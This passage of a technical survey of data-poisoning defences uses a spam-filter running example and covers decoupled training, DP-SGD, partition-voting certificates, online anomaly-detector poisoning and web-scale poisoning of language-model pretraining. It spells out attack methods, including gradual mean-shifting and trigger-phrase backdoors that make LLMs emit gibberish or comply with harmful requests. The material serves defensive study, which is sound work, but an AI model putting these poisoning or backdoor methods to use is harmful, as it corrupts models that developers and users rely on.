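The distortions in step 1 damage the trigger, and without labels the network can't connect it to the target class. A dog picture with a trigger and the label "cat" still has the features of a dog, so in step 2 the label is hard to fit and the picture has a high loss. This reverses the rule in Anti-Backdoor Learning, where a low loss is suspicious because the network can use the trigger to fit the wrong label quickly.

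Huang and colleagues tested four attacks on CIFAR-10 and three of them on a subset of ImageNet. The attacks succeeded at least 90% of the time without a defence and less than 2% of the time with decoupled training. Accuracy on ImageNet barely changed, but on CIFAR-10 it fell by 2 to 5 percentage points. The defence still worked with 20% of the training set poisoned.

Most of the protection comes from learning the features without labels. When Huang and colleagues learned the features with labels and left the other steps unchanged, the attacks succeeded at least 98% of the time. When they stopped after training the final layers, the attacks succeeded 5% to 7% of the time, but accuracy was only about 82%. Fine-tuning with half of the labels raised accuracy above 91%.

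Huang and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, in which the attacker had the entire clean data set, knew the network's design and could change every pixel. The attacker trained a feature network, then designed a trigger to make the poisoned images cluster together in that network's features. The attack succeeded 99.7% of the time against ordinary training and 1.0% of the time against decoupled training. They think it failed against decoupled training because the trigger was tuned to one trained network, and the defender's network started from different random values.

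That test doesn't cover every way of attacking the features. Huang and colleagues mention earlier work on planting backdoors in networks that learn without labels, but exclude it because, they say, such attacks require control over more than the data. The test therefore makes the resistance of step 1 plausible for the attacks they tried, but doesn't show that it holds in general.

### Correct labels and a low loss

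Clean-label poison challenges the assumption that a low loss makes a label trustworthy, because many of the poisoned samples may stay in the trusted half. Decoupled training can still work, as it reduced the success rate of the one clean-label attack among the four that Huang and colleagues tested from 99% to at most 0.34%. But *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* warns that some defences that need no clean data struggle with clean-label attacks, because the model can still learn the trigger.

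Loss is an even poorer guide to targeted poisoning. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, made 500 such poisoned images and looked for the smallest group that made the attack succeed. That group was about 8% of the poisoned images when they trained a network from scratch and about 90% when they trained only the last layer of an existing network. The images in the group did not have the highest loss, and dropping high-loss images during training removed many clean images without stopping the attack.

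Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman found a different sign of poison, which is that a poisoned image's gradient (its push on the network's parameters) soon has few close neighbours. For the attack to work, this gradient has to move away from the image's own class and towards that of the target, and it takes a different path for each image because each started as a different picture. The researchers' method, EPIC, repeatedly selects the most central samples in each class, assigns every other sample to the nearest of them, and drops any central sample with no others assigned to it. They report that EPIC, which needs no clean data, made several targeted attacks ineffective with a slight loss of accuracy.

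EPIC may discard rare but useful mail, because a legitimate message that resembles no other could also be isolated. It would probably keep the 500 harmless letters with the Pascal quotation, because they resemble one another and the rest of the ham. Decoupled training might keep them in its trusted half for the same reason. Whether the network then learned the quotation as a sign of ham would depend on the features from step 1, and email has no obvious equivalent of cropping and recolouring that would remove a sentence.

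### Limiting the pull of each sample

A defender can also avoid judging samples and limit how strongly each one affects training. The usual method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), comes from privacy research, where the aim is to stop a model from revealing much about any single training sample. For each batch of B samples, it replaces the average gradient with

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \min\!\left(1, \frac{c}{\|g_i\|}\right) + \text{noise}\right),$$

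where *g* is a sample's gradient and *c* is the greatest length allowed. The added random noise hides small remaining effects.

Suppose the clipping threshold *c* is 2. A mislabelled letter with a gradient of length 20 then has a tenth of its original pull, while a clean message with a gradient of length 1 is unaffected. But twenty poisoned messages with gradients of length 1 are also unaffected, and if they all pull in the same direction, their combined pull is 20, the same as the mislabelled letter's before clipping. Clipping therefore limits a few extreme samples much better than many moderate ones.

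Li, Miller and colleagues included this method in their email comparison, with a limit of 2.0 and a small amount of noise. The table gives the accuracy of two filters.

| Ham messages labelled spam | Linear filter, no defence | Linear filter, clipping and noise | Recurrent network, no defence | Recurrent network, clipping and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 96.5% | 96.3% | 83.4% |
| 2,000 | 84.6% | 92.3% | 91.1% | 81.2% |
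| 4,000 | 79.3% | 81.3% | 86.7% | 73.5% |
| 6,000 | 75.0% | 63.1% | 80.3% | 68.2% |

The method helped the linear filter against weaker attacks but made it worse against the strongest, probably because clipping also weakens the influence of honest messages that contradict the poison. The recurrent network did worse with the method than with no defence in every test, including the one without poison. Li, Miller and colleagues suggest that the settings may be the cause, because the researchers who proposed them chose them for logistic regression. In the embedded scenario, the company has no clean validation set for choosing better ones.

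The results varied just as much on other data. On text from five newsgroups, under the strongest attack, clipping and noise raised a linear classifier's accuracy from 52.8% to 76.5%. On five classes of CIFAR-10, clipping and noise lowered a deep network's accuracy from 74.3% to 68.5%, and training took 2,763 seconds, compared with 835 for ordinary training.

Huang and colleagues tested DP-SGD against backdoors and found an even larger loss of accuracy. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results, with accuracy on clean images before the slash and attack success rate after it.

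| Attack | No defence | Clipping and noise | Decoupled training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 94.9% / 100% | 44.2% / 14.6% | 92.4% / 1.0% |
| Blend | 94.1% / 98.3% | 53.1% / 20.7% | 92.2% / 1.7% |
| WaNet (slightly warped images) | 94.3% / 98.6% | 52.1% / 39.8% | 91.2% / 0.4% |
| Clean-label | 94.9% / 99.3% | 44.3% / 8.0% | 89.7% / below 0.1% |

These were the best results for clipping and noise from a search through many settings, and the company could not run that search without knowing the trigger. A network that classifies only half of all clean images correctly is of little use, even if most attacks on it fail. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman also report that earlier work had shown that a targeted attack called Gradient Matching works even against differentially private training.

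### Letting many models vote

Voting offers something that the other methods lack, which is a certificate. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, train many models on separate parts of the data so that each training sample can influence only one vote:

1. Calculate a number from the content of each sample with a fixed rule, called a hash function, and use it to assign the sample to one of *k* parts.
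2. Train one model on each part, without using the others.
3. Give each new input to all *k* models and return the answer with the most votes.

The hash has to depend only on the sample. If the company put the first 200 messages in one part, the next 200 in another and so on, one message inserted at the beginning would shift messages across every later boundary and could change every model. With a hash, an inserted message changes only one part. Identical copies of a message also go to the same part, so a spammer who sends one message a thousand times can change only one vote.

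Training also has to be repeatable. Otherwise, a model's vote could change because of different random numbers, even though its data stayed the same. Levine and Feizi sort the samples in each part before training and fix the random numbers in advance, though a naive Bayes filter needs neither precaution.

### Deriving the certificate

Suppose the company trains 240 filters, each on about 208 of its 50,000 messages. For one incoming message, 150 filters vote ham and 90 vote spam. Inserting or deleting one training message affects only one filter. At worst, that filter switches its vote from ham to spam, which shrinks the gap of 60 by 2. After 29 such changes, ham still leads by at least 121 to 119. After 30, the vote could be tied at 120 each.

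In general, if the leading answer has *n*₁ votes and the runner-up has *n*₂, the answer can't change after

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

insertions or deletions. Here *t* is 0 if the rule for breaking ties favours the leader and 1 if it doesn't. In the example, *r* is 30 or 29.

When an insider edits a message, the edit counts as two changes because it may change the message's hash, which would remove the original from one part and add the new version to another. The same vote therefore protects against 30 inserted messages but only 15 edited ones, or 29 and 14 if ties go against the leader. A changed label counts only once if the hash ignores labels, because the relabelled message stays in its part and can affect only one vote.

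None of this requires clean data. The company counts the votes of filters trained on the archive it has, including any poison. If the attack made at most 29 insertions or deletions, at least 211 of the 240 parts are the same as they would have been without it, and so are the filters trained on them. Filters trained on the clean archive would therefore have cast at least 121 votes for ham. The company can be sure of this without knowing which messages are poisoned or what the clean archive looked like.

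The certificate guarantees that the model gives the same answer it would have given if trained on clean data, and that answer may be wrong. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger doesn't already work on a model trained without poison. A certificate would not stop the spam with the Pascal quotation that gets past even a filter trained on clean data.

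### The price of the guarantee

The certificate also guarantees nothing if the archive contains more poison than the bound allows. If 500 of the 50,000 messages are poisoned insertions spread randomly over 240 parts, only about 30 parts contain none. Even a unanimous vote would guarantee the answer against at most 120 insertions.

To cover 500 insertions, the company would need a gap of at least 1,000 votes and therefore at least 1,000 filters, each trained on about 50 messages. A bigger archive with the same poisoning rate would not help. If a share ρ of N messages is poisoned, the company needs at least 2ρN filters, which leaves each with an average of at most

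$$\frac{N}{2\rho N} = \frac{1}{2\rho}$$

messages. That is 50 messages at a poisoning rate of 1% and 500 at a rate of 0.1%, and only if the filters all agree.

Fifty examples may be enough to learn a simple task but not a difficult one, as Levine and Feizi's results reflect. The table shows how much poison they could guarantee against for at least half of the test images. The figures for changed labels come from a version in which every model also learns from all the images without their labels, which is safe only if the attacker has not tampered with the images.

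| Data set | Inserted or deleted images | Changed labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | More than 500 (0.8% of the training set) | More than 600 (1.0%) |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 9 (0.02%) | More than 300 (0.6%) |
| Traffic signs | 20 (about 0.05%) | 176 (about 0.4%) |

Nine images are far fewer than attackers normally use on CIFAR-10. Li, Koren and colleagues found that four of six backdoor attacks succeeded almost every time with 250 poisoned images, or 0.5% of the data. The voting models might still resist such an attack, but the certificate can't guarantee it. Huang and colleagues consider certified defences generally weaker in practice than defences without proofs, because the proofs hold only under certain assumptions.

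Li, Miller and colleagues tested voting with only five parts, to save computation. On five classes of unpoisoned CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 86.3% for a single network to 80.4% for the vote. Under their strongest attack, with 4,000 mislabelled images, the vote was 77.8% accurate and the single network 74.3%. With five models, even a unanimous vote is guaranteed to withstand only two inserted images, so the improvement under attack came from averaging several models rather than from the guarantee. On STL10, which has only 500 training images per class, the vote was less accurate than the undefended network in every test.

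### Overlapping parts and grouping by sender

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the method by making the parts smaller and using each one several times. Instead of *k* parts, the company would make *k* × *d* parts and train *k* × *d* filters, each on *d* of the parts. Every filter is still trained on one *k*th of the archive. Each part is used by *d* filters, so an inserted message can now affect *d* votes, but there are also *d* times as many votes.

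This can give a stronger certificate because some of the affected filters may already vote against the leader. Suppose each part feeds four filters, and ham is ahead. If all four vote ham, poison in that part could shrink the gap by eight votes. If two of them already vote spam, it can shrink the gap by only four. The certificate has to cover an attacker who poisons the parts that can shrink the gap most, so it adds up the largest reductions, but their total may still be smaller than if every affected filter had voted ham. However, the company has to train *d* times as many filters.

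Li, Miller and colleagues tried a simplified version in which each of five networks learned from two neighbouring parts. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 84.1% without poison and 79.8% under the strongest attack, both higher than with separate parts. Training took 3,025 seconds, compared with 2,265 for separate parts. Bagging, a related method, trains each model on a random subset of the data, and its guarantees are only probabilistic.

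If the company has reliable records of origin, it could make voting much more effective by hashing the sender instead of the message. All messages from one sender would then go to the same part, and the certificate would hold up to a certain number of dishonest senders rather than poisoned messages. If one machine sent all 500 letters with the Pascal quotation, they could change only one of the 240 votes. If the spammer used 500 accounts, the letters would again be spread over most of the parts, and the certificate would be no stronger than before. Parts could also correspond to time periods, which would suit a filter that keeps learning.

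## Learners that keep updating on new data

A filter trained once on the archive goes out of date as suppliers, products and spammers change, so the company may want it to keep learning, for example by adding each day's mail to the training set and retraining overnight. An attacker can then poison the filter by sending new mail, without ever having reached the archive. Miller and colleagues describe the ham-like spam from a blacklisted address as an attack on a filter that refines itself on incoming mail.

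The attacker can also spread the poisoning over months. A filter that screens new messages compares them with what it has already learned, so any poison that gets through changes the standard for the next message. Testing each day's batch by its effect on accuracy, as Reject On Negative Impact does for single messages, may not help if each batch does only a little harm.

### Moving the mean one message at a time

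Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, work out how fast an attacker can shift a simple learner that keeps the mean of the data it has accepted and rejects anything too far from that mean.

Suppose a mail server learns what size of message is normal. The mean is 20 KB, and the server accepts any message within 10 KB of it. After accepting a message of size *x*, it updates the mean *c* to

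$$c' = c + \frac{x - c}{n},$$

where *n* is 100, so each new message counts for one hundredth. An attacker wants to send a harmful 45 KB message, which the server would reject. The attacker first sends a harmless message of 30 KB, just inside the limit, which moves the mean to 20.1 KB. The next can be 30.1 KB, which moves it to 20.2 KB. After 150 such messages, the mean is 35 KB and the server accepts the harmful one. The original detector would have rejected every message in the series except the first.

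Kloft and Laskov prove that aiming at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the target, is the best attack on this learner. If *D* is the distance the mean has moved, in multiples of the acceptance limit, then *i* attack messages give *D* = *i*/*n*. If the server remembers every message instead, each new one counts for less than the last, and

$$D \le \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right),$$

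where *n* is now the number of messages at the start. The table applies both results to the example.

| Mean the attacker wants | Messages needed, fixed memory of 100 | Messages needed, growing memory that starts at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 KB | 50 | At least 65 |
| 35 KB | 150 | At least 349 |
| 50 KB | 300 | At least 1,909 |
| 70 KB | 500 | At least 14,742 |

Keeping every old sample makes large shifts very difficult, but it also stops the server from adapting to honest changes, which is the reason for updating at all. Kloft and Laskov considered several rules for which old sample to discard, including the oldest, a random one and the one most similar to the new arrival. The attack still made steady progress against all of them. In a test on recorded web requests, they attacked a detector that kept 250 requests and discarded the one most similar to each new arrival. To get any one of 20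 exploits accepted, the attacker had to replace at most 35% of the stored requests.

### How honest mail holds the mean back

These results assume that the attacker sends all the new data. If the attacker sends only a share ν and the server accepts all the honest mail, the expected shift can never exceed

$$\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}.$$

Each attack message raises the mean by the same amount, but honest messages pull it back harder the further it has moved, so the two effects eventually balance. An attacker who sends 10% of the mail can shift the mean by at most 0.11 times the limit, to 21.1 KB, however long the attack lasts.

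But a server whose mean has moved may start to reject honest mail. Suppose honest messages are spread evenly between 12 and 28 KB. Once the mean passes 22 KB, the smallest ones fall outside the limit and no longer pull the mean back down. If the attacker sends 20% of the mail, the mean settles at about 23.5 KB and the server rejects about a tenth of the honest messages. If the attacker sends more than roughly 24%, the honest messages that the server still accepts can't offset the attacker's, and the mean keeps rising.

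Kloft and Laskov therefore add an alarm. If the server rejects more than a share α of honest data, it goes back to a safe earlier state and stops updating. The bound becomes

$$\frac{\nu + \alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)},$$

which is 0.117 for an attacker with 10% of the mail and an alarm set at 0.5%, hardly more than before. They suggest holding back new data, perhaps for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the rate of false alarms reliably.

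On the web requests, the attacker needed between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the exploit. The shares are this low because Kloft and Laskov had disguised the exploits as normal requests, so they lay only slightly outside the limit. In the one case they simulated, the attack failed at 14% of the traffic and succeeded at 16%, as the theory predicted with its threshold of 15.2%.

### When the starting point is already poisoned

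All of this assumes that the learner starts with clean data. Kloft and Laskov trained their detector only on harmless requests, and the 2012 journal version of their paper states this assumption explicitly. A company that can't confirm its archive is clean has no known safe state to return to. It also can't calculate the false alarm rate unless it has some way of knowing which rejected messages were harmless.

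In the same example, whether the server recovers depends on where the poison left the mean. Suppose the poison moved it to 30 KB and the attacker has since left. The server rejects half of all honest mail at first, but the other half gradually pulls the mean back. With a memory of 100, about 290 honest messages bring it down to 22 KB, where the server accepts all honest mail again. If the mean starts at 40 KB, the server accepts nothing below 30 KB, so it rejects all honest mail and the mean never recovers.

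A long memory now slows recovery. If the server starts from 50,000 remembered messages with a mean of 30 KB and never forgets any, it needs about 470,000 honest messages to bring the mean back to 22 KB. A long memory protects a clean start against new poison but also preserves old poison, and the company has to choose the memory's length without knowing whether its starting data is clean.

### Slow poisoning of a traffic detector

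Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues tested gradual poisoning on traffic measurements from Abilene, a research network with 12 main nodes (*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, 2008). They attacked a detector that uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few directions in which traffic varies most. The detector treats variation in those directions as normal and raises an alarm when traffic departs from them.

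The attacker controls one node and plans to flood part of the network the week after training. During the training week, the attacker sends junk traffic along the same route in widely varying amounts. PCA then includes that variation among the normal directions, so the flood no longer looks anomalous.

After training on clean traffic, the detector missed 4% of floods. Adding an average of 4% to the traffic on the poisoned links doubled the miss rate, and adding 10% raised it to 24%. The more effective version of the attack added more junk traffic when the link was already busy. When the attacker instead built up slowly, by 5% a week over three weeks, the detector had a 50% chance of missing the flood. Letting the detector use more directions did not protect it.

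These figures measure the damage relative to a clean start, but a clean start offers little protection here. A detector that learns only from the previous week's traffic has discarded its clean data after one week.

In *Antidote* (2009), Rubinstein and colleagues replaced PCA with a method that is less sensitive to extreme values. The resulting detector resisted poisoning much better and raised fewer false alarms than the poisoned original. The same principle applies to measuring the spread of a single quantity. The readings 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 12 have a variance of 1.3. Adding a reading of 40 raises the variance to 82, because variance squares each distance from the mean, but the median distance from the median stays at 1.

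Robust measures of this kind work without clean training data, but only if the junk affects a minority of the readings. They also help less against poison that stays within the ordinary range, such as the false sensor readings of 13 in the trimming example.

### Voting across time slices

Cretu and colleagues developed a method for data that was never clean. In 2008, Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, in *Casting out Demons*, started from the observation that a particular attack usually appears in a network's traffic for only a short time. A detector trained on a few hours of traffic will therefore probably not have learned it, even if detectors trained on other hours have. The method works as follows:

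1. Cut a long recording into short slices and train a small detector on each. Cretu and colleagues used 300 hours of traffic and slices of three hours, which gave 100 detectors.
2. Run all of them on every packet in the next 100 hours.
3. Give each packet a score, which is the share of detectors that call it abnormal. Detectors trained on more packets can count for more.
4. Train the final detector only on packets whose score is at most a threshold V.

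If a share *p* of the small detectors has learned an attack as normal, the others should still flag it, so the attack's score is about 1 − *p*. Voting removes the attack if 1 − *p* is greater than V. With V = 0.35, the attack has to be in about 65 of the 100 slices to survive.

Cretu and colleagues tested two existing detectors on traffic to three web servers. Anagram learns which short sequences of bytes occur in normal traffic, and Payl learns how often each byte occurs. The table shows the results before and after cleaning by vote.

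| Detector and server | Attack packets caught, before → after | False alarms, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Anagram, www1 | 0% → 100% | 0.07% → 0.10% |
| Anagram, www | 0% → 100% | 0.01% → 0.34% |
| Anagram, lists | 0% → 100% | 0.04% → 0.10% |
| Payl, www1 | 0% → 76.8% | 0.8% → 6.6% |
| Payl, www | 40% → 61% | 6.0% → 10.4% |
| Payl, lists | 64.2% → 86.5% | 64.1% → 2.4% |

Before cleaning, Anagram missed every attack because the same attacks were in its training data and it had learned them as normal. Even after cleaning, false alarms can far outnumber real ones. The www1 test data had about 775,000 packets, so a false alarm rate of 0.10% means about 775 false alarms alongside 99 attack packets. Cretu and colleagues propose sending every suspicious packet to a closely monitored copy of the server, which can show whether the packet does any harm.

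They also chose V to best detect attacks they already knew about, which an owner who doesn't know which packets are attacks couldn't do. A follow-up, *Adaptive Anomaly Detection via Self-Calibration and Dynamic Updating*, studies how to calibrate and update such detectors without a human operator.

### An attack in every slice

Voting fails against an attacker patient enough to poison every slice of the training data. When Cretu and colleagues put the same attack packet into every slice and into the data to be cleaned, Anagram's detection rate fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%. The false alarm rate hardly changed, so it would not have revealed the problem.

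However, the attack works only if it looks the same each time. In another test, each of the 100 slices contained 20 hidden samples of harmful code, and the data to be cleaned contained another 100. A program disguised every copy differently. The small detectors flagged all 100 because the versions they had learned were too different.

To counter attacks that persist at one site, Cretu and colleagues let sites share models of the traffic they had removed. Each site then also discards anything that matches another site's model. In tests with one poisoned site and two that had caught the attack, this restored detection to 100%. Deleting the matching byte sequences from the poisoned site's detection model took under half a minute, but it increased false alarms by a factor of about two or more, because traffic that is abnormal at one site can be normal at another. Rechecking the training packets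 instead took 11 to 33 minutes and avoided the increase. Cretu and colleagues do not solve the problem that a dishonest site could make others delete honest data.

This method is one of the few designed for the embedded scenario. It uses dates only to separate the slices and does not require any slice to be clean. If the company shuffled its mail before slicing, a frequent attack would appear in every slice and the vote would be useless.

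The method works less well on an archive whose content changes over time. With ten years of mail in 120 monthly slices and V = 0.35, a message survives only if at least 78 of the monthly models accept it. Honest mail about a product launched three years ago could be removed, because 84 of the models were trained on mail from before the launch. The company could vote over the last 12 months only, but an attack would then need to appear in only eight of those months to survive.

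### Guarantees from time stamps

If its dates are reliable, the company can also get a certificate. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023) proposes measuring an attack by how long ago it began ("earliness") and how long it lasted ("duration") instead of by the number of poisoned samples. A learner is robust up to a given earliness or duration if no attack within that limit can change its prediction, however many samples the attacker inserts or removes. The paper uses timing because sending more samples can be easy, but an attacker can't go back and start earlier.

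The company could get such a guarantee by using partition voting with the training data divided by month. Suppose it trains 120 filters, each on one month's mail, and they vote 75 to 45 that a message is ham. Even if 14 filters switch their votes from ham to spam, ham still wins 61 to 59. An attack lasting 13 months can affect at most 14 calendar months, so it can't change the result, no matter how many messages the spammer sends.

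Each filter would learn from only about 417 messages, and filters trained on the oldest mail may classify current mail poorly. If the filters agree less, the guarantee covers only shorter attacks.

A limit on earliness helps an embedded defender only if it has reason to think the attack began recently. If the company has such a reason, it can also leave out recent mail and accept an older filter. A limit on duration doesn't require a clean start, since the 13 months could fall anywhere in the ten years. But it gives no guarantee against a spammer who was active throughout.

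### Attackers who watch each update

Most certificates cover an attacker who poisons a fixed data set before training begins. Bose and Lessard (2025) point out in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* that an attacker who poisons a learner while it updates can observe the effect and adjust. Earlier work had shown that such attackers can be much more powerful.

In the mail server example, suppose the attacker prepares the whole series of messages in advance, with sizes increasing from 30 KB. After 50 messages, the attacker expects the mean to be 25 KB, but honest mail has pulled it back to 24 KB. The server now rejects anything above 34 KB, so it rejects the next message, which is 35 KB, and all the later ones, which are larger. An attacker who can estimate the current mean could send a 34 KB message instead and continue the attack.

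Bose and Lessard show how to calculate certified bounds on the damage an adaptive attacker can do, and use these bounds to design learners that are harder to poison. Kloft and Laskov's bounds for a simple detector are an early example, because they assume an attacker who knows its exact state at every step. Any such bound depends on how much of the new data the attacker controls. It covers poison already in the archive only if the calculation allows for a poisoned starting point.

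Updating can also undermine a partition certificate, which relies on each poisoned message affecting only one part. Suppose the company uses the filter's verdicts as labels for the next day's training, unless an employee corrects them. One poisoned message that changes the result of a close vote can also change the label of a new message, which goes into a different part and may affect other votes later. The certificate still holds for a fixed set of labelled messages, but it no longer limits one message's effect on what the filter learns afterwards. Labels that don't depend on the filter's output avoid this problem.

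### When the learner chooses what to label

The company can't pay someone to label every new message. In active learning, the filter selects for labeling the messages whose labels would improve it most, usually those it classifies with the least confidence. This reduces the labeling work but gives an outsider some control over what the filter learns.

Suppose 1,000 messages arrive each day and employees can label the 20 that the filter is least sure of. A spammer sends 200 messages that mix the vocabulary of spam and ham so evenly that the filter is less sure of them than of any others. All 20 labels then go to the spammer's messages. Even if the employees label every one correctly, the filter learns nothing about honest mail that day and adjusts its boundary to fit examples the attacker chose. This resembles a clean-label attack, with the company supplying the correct labels.

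One remedy is to choose some of the messages at random. If the filter picks ten and the company draws the other ten at random, about eight of the random ten are honest. The spammer's messages still take up about 12 of the 20 labels, but the filter now gets about 240 labeled honest messages a month instead of none. Choosing all 20 at random would raise that to about 480, but the company would lose the benefit of active learning when there is no attack.

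Random selection is even more useful if the filter already has a backdoor. A filter that has learned the Pascal quotation as a sign of ham will classify spam containing it as ham with high confidence, so selecting messages by uncertainty would never pick that spam for labelling. If 1% of incoming mail is spam with the quotation, ten randomly selected messages a day will include one about every ten days, giving the employee who labels it direct evidence of the problem. This works without a clean start, provided the labellers are honest and read the messages.

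### Feedback from users

Bose and Lessard are mainly concerned with foundation models, large models that developers adapt to many tasks. Developers often fine-tune them on user feedback, such as ratings of the model's answers, and some users may be hostile. A user who writes the question and rates the answer influences both the input and the training signal. If the model is public, the same user can question it again after each update to see whether the attack is working.

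The overall share of false ratings can be misleading, as the overall poisoning rate was for a single class of mail. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer collects a million honest ratings a week, 200 of them on one obscure subject. An attacker who submits one false rating on that subject from each of 300 accounts contributes 0.03% of all ratings but 60% of those on the subject. A method that follows the majority would accept the attacker's ratings on that subject, while its accuracy on everything else stayed the same.

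Limiting each account to one rating per subject doesn't stop this attacker, who already has 300 accounts. Requiring many ratings before the model learns anything about a subject makes the attack harder, but the model also learns less from honest users with unusual questions. Records of who gave each rating would let the developer look for accounts that rate only one subject or always agree with each other.

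A developer can also compare each new version with the one before, but slow poisoning may pass every such test. In the mail server example, the mean never moved by more than 0.1 KB at a time, but it moved by 15 KB overall. Comparing each version with a much older one would reveal the total change, though not whether honest users or an attacker caused it. If the older version was already poisoned, the comparison would also miss any poisoning the two share.

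## Large models trained on web data and model-written text

The company could eventually read all 50,000 of its messages, but the developer of a large language model can't read all of the model's training data. The model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text, and then through fine-tuning on a smaller set of examples. A common rule is to use 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with 13 billion parameters needs 260 billion tokens. One person reading 250 words a minute without a break would take about 1,500 years to read them.

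Most of this text comes from people the developer doesn't know. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open pretraining set (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*). The archive records each page's address and crawl date, but not who wrote each passage. Large models therefore face the embedded scenario by default. A developer that also licenses books from a publisher may be able to use them as a trusted base set, but it still has to judge everything else.

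### From a web page into the training set

In 2023, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* how cheaply an outsider could alter training data taken from the web. The publishers of some image data sets release only a list of web addresses, and each developer downloads the images. Anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can put different images at those addresses. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images, costs roughly $60. Carlini and colleagues also considered malicious edits to Wikipedia.

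Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, so Graf and colleagues looked for a way to poison other web pages and found one in public comment sections. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced existing comments in saved copies of web pages with poisoned ones averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the pages through the tools that built Dolma 3. The table shows the share of pages that passed each step, out of those that passed the previous one.

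| Step | Share that passed |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The poisoned comment is still there after text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes rule-based filters, such as limits on length and repetition | 28.8% |
| The page passes the filter for English | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All steps together | 0.13% |

Pages with their original comments passed the three filters only slightly more often, 7.2% of the time compared with 5.5%. The filters' decisions depended mostly on the page around the comment.

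Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than all of Wikipedia, but an attacker would have to comment on every suitable page in the crawl to reach that share. The chance of success is 0.13% for a page picked at random, but about 4% per comment if the attacker skips pages without comments. Even 4% may be an overestimate, because some sites block automated comments in ways that a saved page doesn't reveal.

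Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In another test, this removed gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two-thirds of the claims meant to change a model's opinions. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training, treating pages with open comment forms as riskier, and comparing copies of the same page from different crawls. The comparison helps only if the crawler saved a copy before the attack.

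In *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, Gupta and Passerone (2026) built a filter that looks specifically for poison, unlike any of the filters in that test. It is meant for image collections that software assembles without human labelling. One such collection started with selected images and grew to 142 million by adding similar ones from a pool of 1.2 billion web images. An attacker could try to get poisoned images into such a collection by making them resemble the selected ones.

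Their detector uses an existing model, ImageBind, to convert each image into features, which it passes to a simple classifier trained on labelled clean and poisoned images. The best version needed only 100 labelled images to classify the other 900 in its test set without error. It also did best on two collections of face photographs, but the detectors were weaker against one of three methods for making poisoned images.

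A developer in the embedded scenario has no such labelled images. The poisoned images in these tests were also adversarial examples, images altered to fool an already trained network. Gupta and Passerone did not train a model on the images before or after filtering, so their results don't show how much harm the detector would prevent.

### A near-constant number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that some backdoors take nearly the same number of poisoned samples regardless of the size of the model and its training set. Researchers used to express the amount of poison needed as a percentage of the training set, which implied that larger models were safer because they train on more data and an attacker would have to supply more text.

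Researchers pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The attack aimed to make the finished model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured this by perplexity, roughly how unpredictable a text is, and counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

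Perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack did not succeed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a trigger that made a partly trained model switch from English to German. At poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack's success rate for a given number of poisoned examples.

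The experiments by Graf and colleagues also roughly fit this pattern. They trained models on comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault, and measured how often the model preferred the favoured company. About 260,000 poisoned tokens raised this by 9.5 percentage points in a 65-million-parameter model. About 280,000 raised it by 11.1 points in a 709-million-parameter model, although the poisoning rate was a tenth as high.

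This is likely because ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it gives the model little evidence against the backdoor. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution.

Poison that lowers a model's general quality behaves differently, because clean text does contradict it. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained matched pairs of models with and without randomly corrupted text. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text approximately followed

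$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a},$$

where ε is the poisoning rate, and C and *a* depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. If *a* were 1, diluting the same poison with clean text until the rate fell to a tenth would cut the damage to a tenth as well. In this kind of attack, a larger clean data set does offer some protection.

### What rare poison does to defences

If documents average 1,000 tokens, the largest training set in the experiments by Souly and colleagues contains 260 million documents, and the 250 poisoned ones are about one in a million. The table compares this with the mail archive when 500 of its 50,000 messages are poisoned.

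| Defence | Mail archive | Web text |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the 1% that the model learns fastest (Anti-Backdoor Learning) | All 500 isolated messages could be poisoned | At least 99.99% of the 2.6 million isolated documents are clean |
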